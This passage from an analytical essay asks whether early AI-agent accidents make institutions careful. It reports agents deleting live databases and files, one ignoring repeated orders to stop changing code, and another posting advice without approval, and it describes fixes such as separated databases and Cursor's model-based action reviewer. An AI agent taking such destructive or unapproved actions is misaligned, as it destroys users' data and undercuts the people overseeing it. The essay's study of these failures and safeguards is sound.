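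Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly count the lost inbox as another early test, since people learned about compaction with little harm done. But the real setting always differs from the trial in some way. Their essay describes a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a reason adoption in medicine is slow, but hospitals were using the tool before anybody found the flaw.

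### Whether institutions heed warnings

Even a clear warning helps only if people act on it. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, argues that they often won't. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, but the post is mostly about systems only slightly more capable than people. According to the post, most stories about AI disasters assume that people are fairly competent, so the AI has to be brilliant. A less impressive system could do terrible harm if institutions ignored early warnings, perhaps even deaths, or skipped a safety measure because it raised costs by 2%.

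The author lists embarrassing incidents as evidence. At OpenAI, a programming error reversed a model's training signal, so the model learned to write the most sexually explicit text it could. The team was asleep and found out only after training had finished. At Meta, an internal agent posted advice without approval, and an employee who followed it temporarily exposed sensitive data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, says that he warned in a memo that the company's security was inadequate, that HR told him his concerns were unconstructive, and that he later lost his job.

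These stories show that clever organizations make silly mistakes, but most don't show anyone ignoring a warning. The Aschenbrenner case does, if his account is right. The list also leaves out warnings that worked, which rarely make good stories. The systems the author has in mind have recognizably bad goals and human helpers, unlike the agents at issue here. The doubt about institutions still applies, and it matters just as much for agents that mean no harm.

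One commenter hopes for a near-miss that does severe damage, because it would make organizations much more careful, though tired and rushed individuals would still make mistakes. Another commenter agrees and suggests that most futures in which humanity survives include something like it. A third points out that a disaster could disrupt chip factories and research labs without killing everyone, which would slow AI development even if nobody learned from it.

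The nuclear false alarms offer some support for both sides. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tightened their rules after the alarms of 1980. But a frightening alarm in November 1979 had not prevented the 1980 alarms, which had a different cause. Organizations seem better at fixing a fault that has just embarrassed them than at finding other faults in advance.

### What Replit, Railway and Cursor changed

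After agents deleted customers' data, the companies involved made real improvements. Replit's chief executive announced changes within 72 hours of the loss of Lemkin's database, according to SaaStr, Lemkin's company. The agent had been working on the same database that served live users. Replit began giving each application a separate development database. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that this change was then in beta. Replit's current documentation states that the agent's sessions connect to the development database and that published applications use another.

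This fix doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, since an agent that deletes everything it can reach will delete only test data. Replit also made it easier to restore old versions and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The remaining problem was how to enforce Lemkin's order to stop changing the code, which he had given eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr doubted that the new features would enforce it.

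Besides adding the 48-hour delay, Railway now delays deleting backups, according to Abdelwahab. When he wrote, it had not yet redesigned the form that made it easy to create an overly powerful token. Both delays protect only whole volumes, so they would not have saved the science-education business.

Cursor's security documentation said that terminal commands needed the user's approval by default, but people had stopped reading the requests. Gomes and McPeak describe the replacement, now the default for new users, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. A second, smaller model judges whether the user's request justifies any action that existing rules don't already cover. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and usually gives the agent a reason, so that the agent can find a safer way. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of conversations.

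Auto-review might have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which the user hadn't requested. But Gomes and McPeak present it as a way to reduce excessive prompts, not as a response to any accident. The 4% figure doesn't show how many destructive actions get through. In testing, the reviewer sometimes gave different answers to the same case, which Gomes and McPeak treated as a sign that its instructions needed tightening.

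Similar accidents happened again. In *More deleting my files*, an earlier complaint, Cursor's staff had admitted that a setting meant to prevent file deletion doesn't always work, because the model might delete files another way. In *Critical incident*, Cursor's staff called destructive commands outside the project a "known issue". Another user reported deleted files in *Cursor delete files*, on a version built five weeks after the PocketOS accident. The staff replied that the user's settings should have prevented the agent from running such a command by itself, so the cause is unclear.

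In July 2026, a year after Replit separated its databases, the developer of the comparison website repeated the earlier mistake by connecting an agent directly to a live database. Replit had learned to prevent this on its own platform, but the developer was setting up the connection himself and hadn't learned the same lesson.

### Which accident rate would count

Repeated accidents don't by themselves refute the deployment argument, because people are using agents much more. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Another Anthropic study found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. If use doubles and accidents rise by half, the accident rate falls by a quarter, as we would expect if people were learning.

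Even the number of accidents per run can mislead, because owners may be giving agents more access. Suppose agents make a million runs in one year, 1% of them with access to live data, and one in 1,000 of those destroys something, causing 10 accidents. The next year agents make four million runs, 5% of them with live access, and one in 5,000 of those destroys something, causing 40 accidents. The rate per run hasn't changed, but the rate among runs with live access has fallen by four-fifths. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this pattern, in which owners give agents more access as the agents become safer.

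One way to test whether early failures restrain weak agents is to measure destructive failures per run among agents with the same level of access. If that rate stayed level or rose while owners kept widening access, early failures would not be restraining anybody. A more direct test would be to check whether agents with bad records on small jobs get fewer permissions later. Lists of accidents can't support either test because they don't include the number of runs, and Anthropic's study counts tool calls but not accidents. Railway or Cursor could probably calculate the failure rate from their own logs.

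The total number of losses still matters for catastrophic risk. In the example, agents became five times safer with live data but destroyed things four times as often. If a fixed share of those losses could have become catastrophes, the danger would have quadrupled while people were learning.

For the most dangerous tools, there may be no useful estimate of the accident rate before the first disaster. Suppose 300 waterworks each let an agent control the chlorine for a year, and nothing goes wrong. Even if each plant had a 1% chance of a serious accident every year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. If 3,000 plants then adopted the agent because of that record, they should expect about 30 serious accidents in the following year at the same 1% risk.
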